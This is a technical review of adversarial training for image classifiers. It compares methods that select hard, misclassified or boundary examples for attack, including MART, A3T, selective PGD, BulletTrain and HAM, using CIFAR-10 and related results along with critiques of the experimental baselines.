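A support-vector machine that tolerates errors treats every misclassified point as a support vector, even one far on the wrong side of the boundary, such as a point at −20 that someone labelled B by mistake. Cross-entropy gives such a point more influence than one on the boundary. In a two-class problem, an example on the boundary has a gradient of size 0.5, while a mislabelled example has a gradient of size 0.99 if the model gives its assigned label a probability of 0.01. Selecting examples by gradient size therefore favours the worst mistakes over the examples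 near the boundary that the boundary argument recommends.

The examples a model gets most wrong are often bad to train on. When Paul and colleagues trained on a small part of the data, they got the best results by leaving out the highest-scoring examples, and this helped more when they had deliberately corrupted some labels. There are also proofs that harder training examples lead to worse generalisation in adversarial training. A trainer who accepts the boundary argument should therefore select examples with margins near zero, whether positive or negative, and be wary of those with large negative margins.

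### Wang and colleagues' test of misclassified examples

The main evidence that misclassified examples matter most comes from Wang, Zou and colleagues, who introduced MART. They first trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 using full adversarial training, with ten-step PGD and a perturbation limit of 8/255. The network correctly classified 87% of the unaltered training images. The 13% it misclassified, about 6,500 images, formed one group, and an equal number of correctly classified images formed the comparison group.

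They then retrained the same network several times, each time changing how they treated one group and applying the usual attack to all other images. They measured robust accuracy on test images with twenty-step PGD and published the results as curves over 100 epochs, without final numbers.

| Change in treatment | Effect when applied to misclassified images | Effect when applied to correctly classified images |
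|---|---|---|
| No attack | Robust accuracy fell drastically | Fell slightly |
| One-step attack (FGSM) instead of PGD | Hardly changed | Tended to fall |
| Extra penalty if the attack changes the model's output | Rose significantly | Rose less |

The "no attack" result supports selecting mistakes, but the comparison is biased towards the misclassified group. When that group was left unattacked, training included no attacked misclassified images at all. The other group was only about 15% of the correctly classified images, so some 37,000 similar images were still attacked and could make up for the ones that weren't. The experiment shows that a trainer can't safely exempt the misclassified images from attack, but not that attacking them alone would be enough.

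The result with the one-step attack suggests the opposite. For training on misclassified images, one step worked as well as ten, but correctly classified images needed all ten. On this evidence, a trainer could save compute by attacking every image but using fewer steps on the misclassified ones, much as Hua and colleagues do.

Gui, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm*, though in training that uses only one-step attacks. Such training can suffer catastrophic overfitting, in which the model suddenly learns to withstand the one-step attack and loses nearly all resistance to PGD. When Gui and colleagues attacked only the misclassified images and trained on the others unaltered, training was unstable and robust accuracy was much lower than when they attacked only the correctly classified ones. Attacking every image gave higher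 robust accuracy than attacking only the correctly classified ones, but training was less stable.

This result is evidence against attacking only misclassified images, but its strength is unclear. Misclassified images are usually a minority of the training set, so the run that attacked only those probably had far fewer attacked images. A control run with the same number of attacked images, chosen at random, would have separated the effect of number from the effect of difficulty.

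### The MART loss

Wang, Zou and colleagues started from a count of errors that includes images the model classifies correctly, and they did not conclude that training should drop those images. A correctly classified image adds 1 to the count if the attack makes the model err. A misclassified image adds 1 if the model is still wrong after the attack, and another 1 if the attack changes the model's answer. They reasoned that getting a misclassified image right under attack may be too hard, but the model can at least learn to give the same answer with and without the attack.

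Counts have no useful gradient, so the actual loss replaces each with a smooth quantity:

$$\ell_{\text{MART}} = \underbrace{-\log p_y(\hat x) - \log\Big(1-\max_{k\neq y}p_k(\hat x)\Big)}_{\text{boosted cross-entropy}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\hat x)\big)\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)$$

where x is the unaltered image and x̂ the attacked one.

- **Cross-entropy on the attacked image**, −log p_y(x̂), is the loss in full adversarial training.
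- **The margin term**, −log(1 − max p_k(x̂)), grows as the strongest wrong class gains probability.
- **The consistency penalty** comes from TRADES. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) between the two outputs, and MART multiplies it by the weight 1 − p_y(x).

The following calculation uses three classes, with the correct one listed first, and λ at 6.

| | Misclassified image | Easy image |
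|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, unaltered | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Probabilities, attacked | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 |
| Cross-entropy | 2.30 | 0.36 |
| Margin term | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| KL × weight × λ | 0.157 × 0.7 × 6 = 0.66 | 0.122 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.07 |
| Total | 4.57 | 0.65 |

MART trains on every image, and easy images still contribute their full cross-entropy and margin terms to the loss. When Wang, Zou and colleagues applied the weighted consistency penalty to a random half, a random three quarters or all of the training images, robust accuracy rose steadily as the share increased.

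The penalty has a weakness on the images it emphasises, because it falls when the two outputs agree, even on the wrong class. In the table, the output for the attacked image could match the output for the unaltered one exactly and still give the wrong class a probability of 0.60. Dong, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2023), in *The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend*, argue that matching outputs in this way can misguide training.

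Wang, Zou and colleagues reported that MART improved a large network's robust accuracy under PGD by nearly six points. When two later groups retested MART with AutoAttack, most of the gain disappeared.

| CIFAR-10 test | Network | Full adversarial training (clean / robust) | MART (clean / robust) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Zou and colleagues, PGD | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.30% / 52.68% | 84.17% / 58.56% |
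| Dong and colleagues, PGD | ResNet-18 | 83.80% / 51.40% | 82.20% / 53.94% |
| Dong and colleagues, AutoAttack | ResNet-18 | 83.80% / 47.68% | 82.20% / 48.04% |
| Kanai and colleagues, AutoAttack | ResNet-18 | 81.6% / 48.0% | 78.3% / 46.9% |
| Kanai and colleagues, AutoAttack | WideResNet-34-10 | 85.6% / 51.9% | 81.5% / 50.4% |

MART did better on other data. Both groups found it ahead on CIFAR-100, by 0.2 and 1.4 points, and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, by 1.3 and 2.4 points, though its clean accuracy was lower in all these tests. Some of its benefit also comes from the boosted cross-entropy, a part of the loss that treats all images alike, whether or not the model misclassifies them. Replacing it with ordinary cross-entropy substantially lowered robust accuracy in the original experiments.

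### Attacking an input that is already wrong

An attack is meant to make a model misclassify an image that it would otherwise classify correctly. Wang, Zou and colleagues therefore call an adversarial example "undefined" if the model already misclassifies the unaltered image. PGD still runs on such an image, raising the loss further and moving the image deeper into the region of the wrong class.

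Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues (2022), in *A3T*, blame these images for part of the clean accuracy that adversarial training loses, because a large network may bend its boundary sharply to fit them. Their method, accuracy-aware adversarial training, attacks the label ŷ that the model predicts for the unaltered image, then trains on the true label y:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,\hat y\big), \qquad \min_\theta L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^*),\,y\big)$$

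The alteration moves a misclassified image away from the wrong answer but leaves a correctly classified one unchanged, because ŷ then equals y.

Suppose a linear classifier labels a point positive when its score, x₁ + x₂ − 1, is above zero. The point (0.4, 0.4) belongs to the positive class but has a score of −0.2. If each coordinate can change by at most 0.05, the usual attack moves the point to (0.35, 0.35), lowering the score to −0.3, while A3T moves it to (0.45, 0.45), raising the score to −0.1.

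Altinisik and colleagues prove that, for any linear classifier, the A3T version of a misclassified point is never farther from the boundary than the version the usual attack produces. If the score is s and the largest permitted change is c, the usual attack puts the point at a distance proportional to |s| + c, and A3T puts it at a distance proportional to the difference between |s| and c. When c is larger than |s|, A3T moves the point to the correct side. Tao, Feng and colleagues, in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, use the term "hypocritical examples" for such inputs, which the model gets right only because someone altered them. With more than two classes, moving a point away from the predicted class may put it in another wrong class.

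On CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-34-10, A3T reached 88.98% clean accuracy and 54.59% robust accuracy under PGD at its best epoch, compared with 84.24% and 56.27% for a version of MART with ordinary cross-entropy. Under AutoAttack, A3T scored 52.07%, almost the same as the 51.9% that Kanai and colleagues got with full adversarial training on the same type of network. A3T's clean accuracy is 3.4 points higher than theirs, though differences in training set-up could account for some of that. Altinisik and colleagues list full adversarial training at 44.04% under AutoAttack, but that figure is the old RobustBench entry for the 2018 method.

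Altinisik and colleagues also tested A3T on six text-classification tasks, applying the attacks to the language model's internal representation of the words. A3T averaged 88.4% accuracy on clean examples, compared with 84.4% for full adversarial training. Most of this gap comes from one task, on which A3T scored 88.9% and full adversarial training 69.8%. Excluding that task, A3T's lead is about one point. Under attack, A3T averaged 51.9% and full adversarial training 49.1%, but A3T was ahead on only three of the six tasks.

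Dong and colleagues apply a related idea to the consistency penalty. They keep the usual attack but compare the model's output on the attacked image with its output on a copy altered to make the correct answer more likely, so the target no longer comes from a misclassified original. With this method, ResNet-18 reached 85.01% accuracy on clean images and 49.11% under AutoAttack, 1.2 and 1.4 points higher than with full adversarial training in the same study.

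## Attacking only the selected examples and training normally on the rest

The most direct test of the case for hard examples is to attack some of the training images, leave the rest unaltered, and compare this with full adversarial training. Three groups published this comparison between 2024 and 2026. One found that attacking half the images gives almost the same robust accuracy as attacking all of them, and that a random half does about as well as the hardest half. The other two reported that attacking 20% to 30% of each batch gives higher robust accuracy than attacking every image, but their full adversarial training baselines were unusually weak.

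### The shared procedure

All three groups run PGD only on the selected part of each batch and train on the other images unaltered. If A is the selected part and R is the rest, the loss in its basic form is

$$\mathcal{L} = w_A\sum_{i\in A} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big) + w_R\sum_{i\in R} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where w_A and w_R set how much each part counts. If A is the whole batch, this is full adversarial training, and if A is empty, it is ordinary training.

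A fair test compares selective attacking with two other runs that use the same network, attack and number of epochs. One is full adversarial training. The other is a control that attacks the same number of images but picks them at random, which shows whether the choice of images matters or only their number.

### Attacking a single class

Losch and colleagues first trained ten networks on CIFAR-10, each with attacks on only one of the ten classes, and tested them with AutoAttack. An ordinary network scores about 0% on this test. Attacking only cats gave the highest robust accuracy on the other nine classes, 37.8%, and attacking only cars gave the lowest, 17.1%. Full adversarial training scores about 72% on the nine classes other than cats, so attacking only cats, a tenth of the images, gave about half the usual robust accuracy on classes that were never attacked in training.

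Attacking only cars during training gave 35% robust accuracy on trucks, while attacking only cats gave 53% and attacking only birds gave 56%, so resemblance between classes doesn't explain which ones are more useful to attack. The more useful classes were harder. Cats had the highest average entropy of the ten classes, and cars were among the easiest.

The spread to other classes depends heavily on how much the attacker can change the input. The figures above are for an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. Attacking only cats gave 58.0% on the other classes at a limit of 0.25 and 12.0% at a limit of 1.0.

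Attacking images from one class during training can give a model some robustness on classes that were never attacked. Losch and colleagues added an eleventh class to CIFAR-10, consisting of 2,500 pictures of rodents from CIFAR-100, and attacked only those. Robust accuracy on the ten original classes reached 33.3%, with less than 5% of the training images attacked.

### The hardest half, the easiest half and a random half

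In their main experiment, Losch and colleagues ranked the training images by entropy, using the ordinary classifier described earlier, and attacked the hardest ones regardless of class. They trained for 200 epochs with seven PGD steps. The right-hand column shows the results for TRADES on the attacked images, with a heavier penalty when fewer images were attacked.

| Hardest images attacked, out of 50,000 | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | With TRADES |
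|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 52.1% | 57.2% |
| 10,000 | 59.1% | 62.1% |
| 15,000 | 63.3% | 65.7% |
| 25,000 | 66.3% | 67.7% |
| 35,000 | 67.7% | 68.2% |
| 50,000 (full adversarial training) | 69.0% | 69.0% |

Attacking the first 5,000 images produces most of the gain, and the last 25,000 add only 2.7 points. TRADES closes part of the gap for small selections but lowers clean accuracy somewhat. Spreading the attack across classes also helps. Attacking all 5,000 cats gave 39.0% on the full test set, 13 points less than attacking the 5,000 hardest images from any class.

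Attacking the easiest images first gave much lower robust accuracy than attacking the same number of the hardest images, so the choice of images matters. But random selection did about as well as hardest-first on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the 200-class version of ImageNet, even for small selections. A random set of 5,000 images includes on average only 500 of the 5,000 hardest, yet attacking that random set protected the network about as well as attacking all the hardest ones.

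This is evidence against the argument that images near the decision boundary provide most of the benefit. Losch and colleagues conclude that nearness to the boundary plays a secondary role, and they suggest that variety in the attacked images matters more. They did not test variety directly, but their results are at least consistent with this explanation, since a random selection is varied by construction, while the easiest images probably resemble one another. For someone who only wants to save compute, random selection has the advantage of needing no scores and no preliminary training run, and it performed no worse in this study.

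When Losch and colleagues switched to the more common ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and attacked only the hardest 10% of images, robust accuracy dropped to 0% on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Attacking the easiest 10% or a random 10% did not cause this collapse. They compare it to the catastrophic overfitting seen in one-step training. Using ten PGD steps with a smaller step size reduced the problem but did not remove it. With larger selections, the ℓ∞ results were similar to the ℓ2 results.

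Selective training worked best as preparation for a different task. Losch and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, froze all but the last layer, and replaced that layer with a small new classifier trained on another dataset. Attacking about 30% of the original images gave nearly the same robust accuracy on the new task as attacking all of them. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, attacking 15,000 CIFAR-100 images gave about 22% robust accuracy, compared with 20% for attacking all 50,000.

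However, the attacked images had to be weighted more heavily in the loss. With attacks on 10 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes and equal weights, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 8%. Weighting the attacked images nine times as heavily, to make up for their small number, raised it to 30%. Random selection was again competitive with hardest-first selection, and it was better for transfer from ImageNet to a dataset of flower photographs.

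### Two reports of selection beating full training

Ye and colleagues (December 2025) and Asante and colleagues (October 2026) chose the images to attack afresh in every batch and used the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 with ten PGD steps. Both groups trained networks of the ResNet-18 family on CIFAR-10 and included a random-selection control. The table gives the networks' robust accuracies.

| Training method | Ye and colleagues, 25% attacked (PGD-40) | Asante and colleagues, 20% attacked (PGD-50) | Asante and colleagues, 30% attacked (PGD-50) |
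|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 30.23% | 31.95% | 31.00% |
| Margin selection | 40.25% | 31.92% | 31.46% |
| Gradient matching | 32.19% | – | – |
| Local stability | – | 38.49% | 37.85% |
| Full adversarial training (all attacked) | 38.02% | 36.09% | 36.09% |
| Ordinary training (none attacked) | 11.55% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

In the experiment by Ye and colleagues, selecting images near the decision boundary beat full training by 2.2 points and random selection by 10. They also tried gradient matching, which favours images whose gradient points in nearly the same direction as the batch's average gradient, on the idea that these images influence each update most. It beat random selection by only two points and fell well short of full training. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that is much easier than CIFAR-10, selecting images near the boundary and full training were nearly equal,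 at 91.25% and 91.14%, with random selection at 88.98%.

These results would be stronger with a better test. Ye and colleagues say they evaluate with PGD-20 and AutoAttack, but their tables contain only PGD-40 scores. They also don't give the number of epochs, mention early stopping or report repeated runs, so we can't tell whether a lead of 2.2 points is more than chance. Their undefended network has 11.55% accuracy under attack, while those of Asante and colleagues and RobustBench have 0%, so the attack may have been weaker than its forty steps suggest.

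Selective training also saved less time than claimed. Ye and colleagues describe a nearly twofold reduction on CIFAR-10, but their times are 198.53 minutes for selective training and 255.62 for full training, a saving of 22%. Counted in forward and backward passes as before, full training takes 23 units per image. Attacking a quarter of the images takes 5, and scoring and training add roughly 4 or 5 more, so the saving should have been close to 60%. Ye and colleagues do not explain the shortfall. One possible cause is that a graphics processor works less efficiently on a quarter of a batch than on a whole one.

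Asante and colleagues select the images for which the model's output changes most under data augmentation, as measured by the local-stability score described earlier. Attacking only the selected 20% of each batch gave 38.49%, 2.4 points more than full training. They ran every method three times, and the scores for these two varied by only about 0.3 points between runs, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The lead was larger on harder datasets. Local-stability selection scored 18.27% on CIFAR-100, compared with 14.21% for full training, and 12.90% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, compared with 8.81%. On MNIST, full training was slightly ahead.

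Their rerun of margin selection did not reproduce the earlier success. On CIFAR-10, at both selection fractions, it was level with random selection and more than four points behind full training. Margin selection did better than random selection on CIFAR-100 (12.83% against 10.22% with 20% of examples attacked) but worse on Tiny ImageNet (5.85% against 8.79%).

The same thing happened to the loss-based method of Mendonça and colleagues, which trains on only the highest-loss examples in each batch. They had found it better than random selection, mainly in clean accuracy. In the rerun, its robust accuracy was slightly higher than that of random selection at 30% but lower at 20%, where its clean accuracy fell to 44.66%.

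It is unclear how much weight these failed reruns deserve. Researchers often put less effort into tuning a rival method than their own, and the timings are a further reason for doubt. On CIFAR-10, margin selection at a selection fraction of 30% took 98.61 minutes, more than five times the 18.73 minutes for full training. Computing a margin takes just one forward pass per image, which cannot explain such a large slowdown, and Ye and colleagues had measured a saving with their own code. Something in the rerun was very inefficient, and it may have differed from the original in other ways too. Still, only one experiment has shown the ten-point advantage over random selection, and the only published attempt to reproduce it on CIFAR-10 found none.

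### How strong were the full-training runs?

A selective method can beat full adversarial training either because the method is good or because the full-training run was poor. The full-training scores of 38.02% and 36.09% are both low. Full training on CIFAR-10 reached 51.80% in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), about 14 to 16 points higher.

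Those results are not directly comparable. Lee and colleagues used a much larger network, WideResNet-28-10, which should raise the score, but they also tested it with adaptive auto attack, which is stronger than plain PGD and should lower the score. The same network scored 56.44% under PGD.

Results on ResNet-18 allow a closer comparison. The full-training run by Dong and colleagues, in the MART comparison above, scored 51.40% under PGD. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023) reports that *GAT*, one of the methods it compares, scored 53.42% under fifty-step PGD and 47.53% under AutoAttack on the same type of network. The full-training runs in the two selection studies were therefore 13 to 17 points below what a network of this size can reach. The selective runs that beat them, at 38.49% and 40.25%, were also more than ten points short.

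Training length is the most likely cause. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 usually starts with a high learning rate and lowers it late in the run. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* shows that, with the standard 200-epoch recipe, robust accuracy jumps when the learning rate drops at epochs 100 and 150. A run that ends early or never lowers the rate misses those jumps.

Asante and colleagues don't state how many epochs they used, but they analyse copies of the model saved at epochs 8, 12 and 16, and full training took under 19 minutes. They probably trained for far fewer than 200 epochs. Their ordinary network reached only 83.46% clean accuracy, compared with 94.78% for the undefended network on RobustBench, which suggests that its training was also cut short. The figure for Ye and colleagues is 89.27%.

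A lack of early stopping would explain much less. Robust overfitting lowered *GAT*'s score under fifty-step PGD by only 1.7 points between the best and last saved versions, though the drop can be larger for other methods. The choice of attack doesn't explain the low baseline scores either, because they are low even under PGD, which normally gives higher scores than AutoAttack.

The run times are another reason to question the CIFAR-10 comparison by Asante and colleagues. Their full training took about twice as long on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, although the datasets are the same size, while local-stability selection took 16 minutes on both. Based on the number of passes, attacking 20% of the images should save about 60% of the compute. The measured saving was close to that on CIFAR-100 (56%) and Tiny ImageNet (50%), but only 14% on CIFAR-10.

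These times would make sense if full training on CIFAR-10 had run for about half as many epochs as the selective method. If so, the selective method's 2.4-point lead there is weak evidence that it works better. Shorter training cannot explain its lead on CIFAR-100, since full training there seems to have run at least as long. But that baseline is also weak, because its 14.21% is less than half the 31.82% that Lee and colleagues got under PGD with their larger network.

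The choice of images still made a difference, at least in these short runs. Local-stability selection beat random selection by more than six points on CIFAR-10 with the same number of attacked images, and by about eight on CIFAR-100. Whether this advantage would survive a full-length run is unknown, and the results of Losch and colleagues give some reason to doubt it. They trained for 200 epochs with early stopping and tested with AutoAttack. In their experiments, selective training approached but did not exceed the performance of full training, and random selection did about as well as the hardest-first ranking. However, they used a different score and fixed the selection for the whole run, so they did not test local stability or anything close to it.

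A method can also reach a given level of performance sooner without ending up higher. Fan, Liu and Chen (2022) measured this in *Case-Aware Adversarial Training*. Their method records how badly the model did on each image when that image was last attacked, and draws the worst ones more often, with an equal number from each class. It attacks every image it draws and skips the others, so every image in the batch is altered.

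Fan and colleagues report that selection reached 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 0.67 hours, compared with 0.85 for full training, and 60% in 2.37 hours, compared with 7.50. They do not state their attack limit, but it was probably smaller than 8/255, because 60% is well above the usual level for ResNet-18 at that limit. Selection improved faster, so a comparison that stopped both methods after two and a half hours would show it clearly ahead, even if full training caught up later.

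### Varying the strength of the attack

BulletTrain, by Hua and colleagues, varies the number of PGD steps between images, whereas the methods above give each image either the full attack or none. It uses the three groups described earlier and gives ten steps to boundary examples, up to two to robust examples and none to misclassified ones.

They first tested on MNIST which groups of images need to be attacked during training. For this test they sorted the images into the three groups accurately, by attacking each one with ten steps of PGD. They then trained with one group unattacked and varied the number of attack steps on the other two. Attacking every image with seven steps gave 90.6% robust accuracy.

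| Group left unattacked | Best robust accuracy on MNIST |
|---|---|
| None (seven steps for all) | 90.6% |
| Boundary examples | Below 40% |
| Robust examples | 89.2% |
| Misclassified examples | About 91.6% |

Attacking the boundary examples was essential, but attacking the misclassified ones brought no benefit. This seems to contradict the CIFAR-10 experiment by Wang, Zou and colleagues, in which leaving misclassified images unattacked sharply reduced robust accuracy. But Wang, Zou and colleagues fixed the group in advance and never attacked its members, whereas Hua and colleagues sort every batch again, so an image that the model learns to classify correctly becomes a boundary example and gets the full attack. Postponing the attack on a misclassified image may well be safe even if never attacking it is not. MNIST is also a much easier dataset than CIFAR-10, and few of its images stay misclassified.

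On CIFAR-10, Hua and colleagues applied the method to TRADES and MART with a large network, WideResNet-34-10.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, ten steps for all | 84.92% | 56.61% | 1× |
| TRADES, two steps for robust examples | 85.89% | 56.35% | 2.2× |
| TRADES, no steps for robust examples | 87.50% | 52.10% | 2.7× |
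| MART, ten steps for all | 84.17% | 57.39% | 1× |
| MART, two steps for robust examples | 86.60% | 58.74% | 1.9× |

These baselines are sound, unlike those in the two later studies. With two steps for robust examples, BulletTrain came within 0.3 points of full TRADES in less than half the time, saving about 24 of 44.78 hours. The scores stayed close under stronger attacks. Under PGD with 1,000 steps and five restarts, they were 54.41% with BulletTrain and 54.49% without it. Hua and colleagues did not use AutoAttack.

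The group sizes explain the speed-up. On average, 28% of the images were boundary examples, 54% were robust and 18% were misclassified. Boundary examples get ten attack steps, robust examples get two and misclassified examples get none, for an average of 3.88 steps per image. Adding one for the weight update gives 4.88, compared with 11 when every image gets ten attack steps. That is 2.3 times less work, close to the measured speed-up of 2.2.

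The row with no steps for robust examples shows selective adversarial training in the strict sense, with 26% of the images attacked and the rest unaltered. Robust accuracy fell by 4.5 points, partly in exchange for a 2.6-point rise in clean accuracy. Attacking the robust examples with two steps recovered nearly all of the loss and took only a little more time. Images that the model already handles under attack therefore still need to be attacked during training, but a weak attack is enough.

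Hua and colleagues also compared their method with using the same reduced number of attack steps for every image. With three steps per image, robust accuracy was 53.52% and the measured speed-up was 2.5×. With five steps for boundary examples, two for robust ones and none for misclassified ones, robust accuracy was 2.65 points higher, at 56.17%, with a similar speed-up of 2.7×. They did not test giving the extra steps to randomly chosen images. In the experiments by Losch and colleagues, random selection did about as well as choosing the hardest images first, so some of this gain might come from attacking any quarter of the images strongly rather than from finding those near the boundary.

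## Training on hard examples alone and discarding the easy ones

In most of the experiments so far, the model still learned from the images that the trainer chose not to attack. Hard-only training leaves those images out, which saves little extra compute but can drastically affect the model. Adversarial training on a small, fixed set of hard images produces a network whose robust accuracy is no better than guessing. Another published method, which discards easy examples from the middle of training onwards, reportedly achieves higher robust accuracy than full adversarial training. These results are compatible because the two methods discard very different things.

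### Ten thousand images, easy or hard

Liu and colleagues first reported the failure in 2021 and extended the experiments in a 2024 journal version. They trained ResNet-18 networks on 10,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images for 200 epochs, using ten-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255. They ranked the images by average loss and trained one network on the easiest 10,000, one on the hardest 10,000 and one on a random 10,000. Each set had 1,000 images from every class, so an uneven mix of classes can't explain the results.

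Training on the easiest images produced a working model whose robust accuracy did not decline late in training. Training on the random images also produced a working model, but with the usual robust overfitting. On the hardest images, robust accuracy stayed close to chance. Liu and colleagues then tried extending training to about 600 epochs, lowering the learning rate and switching to the Adam optimiser, but none of these changes helped. They found the same pattern on SVHN, using subsets of 20,000 images and a perturbation limit of 0.02, or about 5/255.

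Lee and colleagues ran a similar test with a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, and published exact figures. They ranked images by how often a model misclassified them during training, and measured robust accuracy with adaptive auto attack. The first row of the table shows ordinary training, and the other rows show adversarial training at increasing limits.

| Attack limit | Easiest 10,000 (clean / robust) | Hardest 10,000 (clean / robust) |
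|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.46% / – | 77.60% / – |
| 2/255 | 75.66% / 62.00% | 45.47% / 22.54% |
| 4/255 | 69.65% / 51.51% | 32.17% / 9.04% |
| 8/255 | 61.63% / 39.56% | 19.92% / 8.68% |

At 8/255, the network trained on hard images has a robust accuracy below 10%, the score that a network would get in both columns by always predicting "cat".

An ordinary network learns almost as much from the hard images as from the easy ones, as the first row shows, so bad data alone can't explain the problem, even though some of the hard images are ambiguous or mislabelled. Adversarial training with a limit of only 2/255 lowers clean accuracy by about 3 points for the network trained on easy images and 32 points for the one trained on hard images. Liu and colleagues saw the same gradual worsening as they raised the limit, under both the ℓ∞ and the ℓ2 bound. When they trained with the one-step FGSM attack,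 which doesn't produce real robustness, the hardest images again gave a model well above chance.

A plausible explanation is that a network recognises many hard images by faint patterns, which an attacker can erase. Without those patterns, the network could lower its training loss only by memorising individual images. Lee and colleagues tested this by leaving the 5,000 hardest images out of adversarial training and then attacking those images. The network classified 0% of them correctly, while a network trained on them classified up to 100% correctly. When the researchers left out the 5,000 easiest images instead, the network still classified many of them correctly under attack.

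The 0% is not very surprising, because the hardest 5,000 images are by definition the ones a model most often gets wrong, even while training on them. A network that had never seen them was likely to do badly. The 100% is more informative because it shows that the network can fit these images under attack. The low scores of the hard-only networks show how little of that fitting carries over to new images.

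The shortage of data also contributes, but it can't be the main cause, because 10,000 easy or random images are enough to train a working model. Keeping the easy images in the training set without attacking them doesn't always prevent the problem either. Losch and colleagues still saw it when they attacked only the hardest tenth of CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

### Removing only the easiest fifth

Removing only some of the easy images does far less damage. Lee and colleagues removed 10,000 of the 50,000 images, rather than all but 10,000, and again used WideResNet-28-10, adversarial training at 8/255 and adaptive auto attack.

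| Images removed | Images left | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 51.80% |
| Easiest 10,000 | 40,000 | 49.71% |
| Hardest 10,000 | 40,000 | 53.36% |

The network lost 2.1 points when it was trained without the easiest images. Removing the hardest images instead raised its score by 1.6 points but lowered its clean accuracy somewhat. The network was not trained with 10,000 random images removed, so it is hard to say how much of the 2.1-point loss came simply from having fewer images.

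Removing the easiest 10,000 images causes a drop of two points, while keeping only the hardest 10,000 causes a drop of more than forty. This is partly because removing the easiest fifth still leaves 30,000 images of middling difficulty, and the hardest 10,000 only go from 20% of the training set to 25%. In the hard-only runs, they make up the whole set. The network also handles many of the middling images well, and it can learn much the same things from them as from the ones removed.

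The other part is timing. In their experiments removing different fractions of the images, Lee and colleagues trained on all 50,000 for 90 epochs and removed some only for the last 20. The figures in the table very probably come from this schedule too, because the run without removal has the same scores as in their other tests on it. By epoch 90, a network has already learned most of what it can from the easy images. The 2.1-point loss therefore comes from dropping easy images late, and dropping them from the first epoch might cause a larger loss.

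Discarding the easy examples late in training can still reduce robust accuracy. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues trained on 20,000 images, half of them the hardest in the dataset and half chosen at random. When the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, they continued training in three separate runs, on all the images, only the random half, and only the hard half. Robust accuracy on test images fell in both runs that kept the hard half and rose in the run that used only the random half.

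They also removed the 5,000 hardest images, a tenth of the training set, from the start. The final network then had a robust accuracy of 48.81%, compared with 46.07% when it trained on everything. Keeping those images but giving them random labels produced 45.67%, so their correct labels added almost nothing to robustness. These scores are all for the last version of each network, however. The full-data network in the table above, with the same design and under the same attack, reached 51.80%, so choosing a good stopping point seems to matter more than removing hard images.

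The benefit of removing hard examples also depends on the attack limit. When Lee and colleagues dropped the hardest tenth late in training, robust accuracy at 8/255 rose on all four datasets, though with standard adversarial training the gain on one dataset was only 0.03 points. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell slightly. This fits the subset results, in which hard images were most harmful under the strongest attack.

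### Hard adversarial example mining

In *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness*, Lin, Ji and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for discarding easy examples. They call a model fair if it is about equally robust on every class. Adversarially trained networks are usually unfair in this sense. On CIFAR-10, these networks resist attacks on cars and planes much better than attacks on cats and deer.

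The method, HAM, uses ten-step PGD at 8/255. It trains normally for the first 50 of 120 epochs, then handles each batch as follows.

1. Run the first three PGD steps on every image.
2. Call an image easy if the model still classifies it correctly, and drop it for the rest of that epoch.
3. Run the other seven steps on the remaining images only.
4. Update the model on those images, giving each a weight.

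The weight depends on how abruptly the model's output changed during the attack:

$$w(x) = \begin{cases}\mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(\max_j \big\|f(x^{(j+1)}) - f(x^{(j)})\big\|_1 + \lambda\Big) & \text{if the model is wrong after three steps}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here x⁽ʲ⁾ is the image after j attack steps, f gives the logits, and λ is a constant. The largest jump between two consecutive steps sets the weight. Lin and colleagues reason that an image with one very large jump is vulnerable even to a one-step attack. They don't weight images by the loss itself, because an image with a high loss already influences training strongly and extra weight might lead the model to overfit it.

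"Hard" therefore has a much wider meaning here than in the subset experiments. An image can be typical of its class and correctly classified without an attack, and still count as hard because the attack succeeds at its second step. The label can also change between epochs, so an image that HAM drops in one comes back in the next if the model has become vulnerable to attacks on it.

Lin and colleagues used PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, and tested with twenty-step PGD. The table shows accuracies calculated from their reported error rates. Imagenette is a set of ten ImageNet classes. The last column is the difference between the most and least robust classes, in percentage points.

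| Dataset | Robust accuracy (full training / HAM) | Worst class (full training / HAM) | Gap between classes (full training / HAM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 43.4% / 52.0% | 14.5% / 35.8% | 51.2 / 30.9 |
| SVHN | 50.9% / 61.7% | 34.1% / 53.0% | 31.8 / 32.9 |
| Imagenette | 35.5% / 39.0% | 20.8% / 27.0% | 40.0 / 36.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.6% / 23.0% | 0% / 1% | 73 / 75 |

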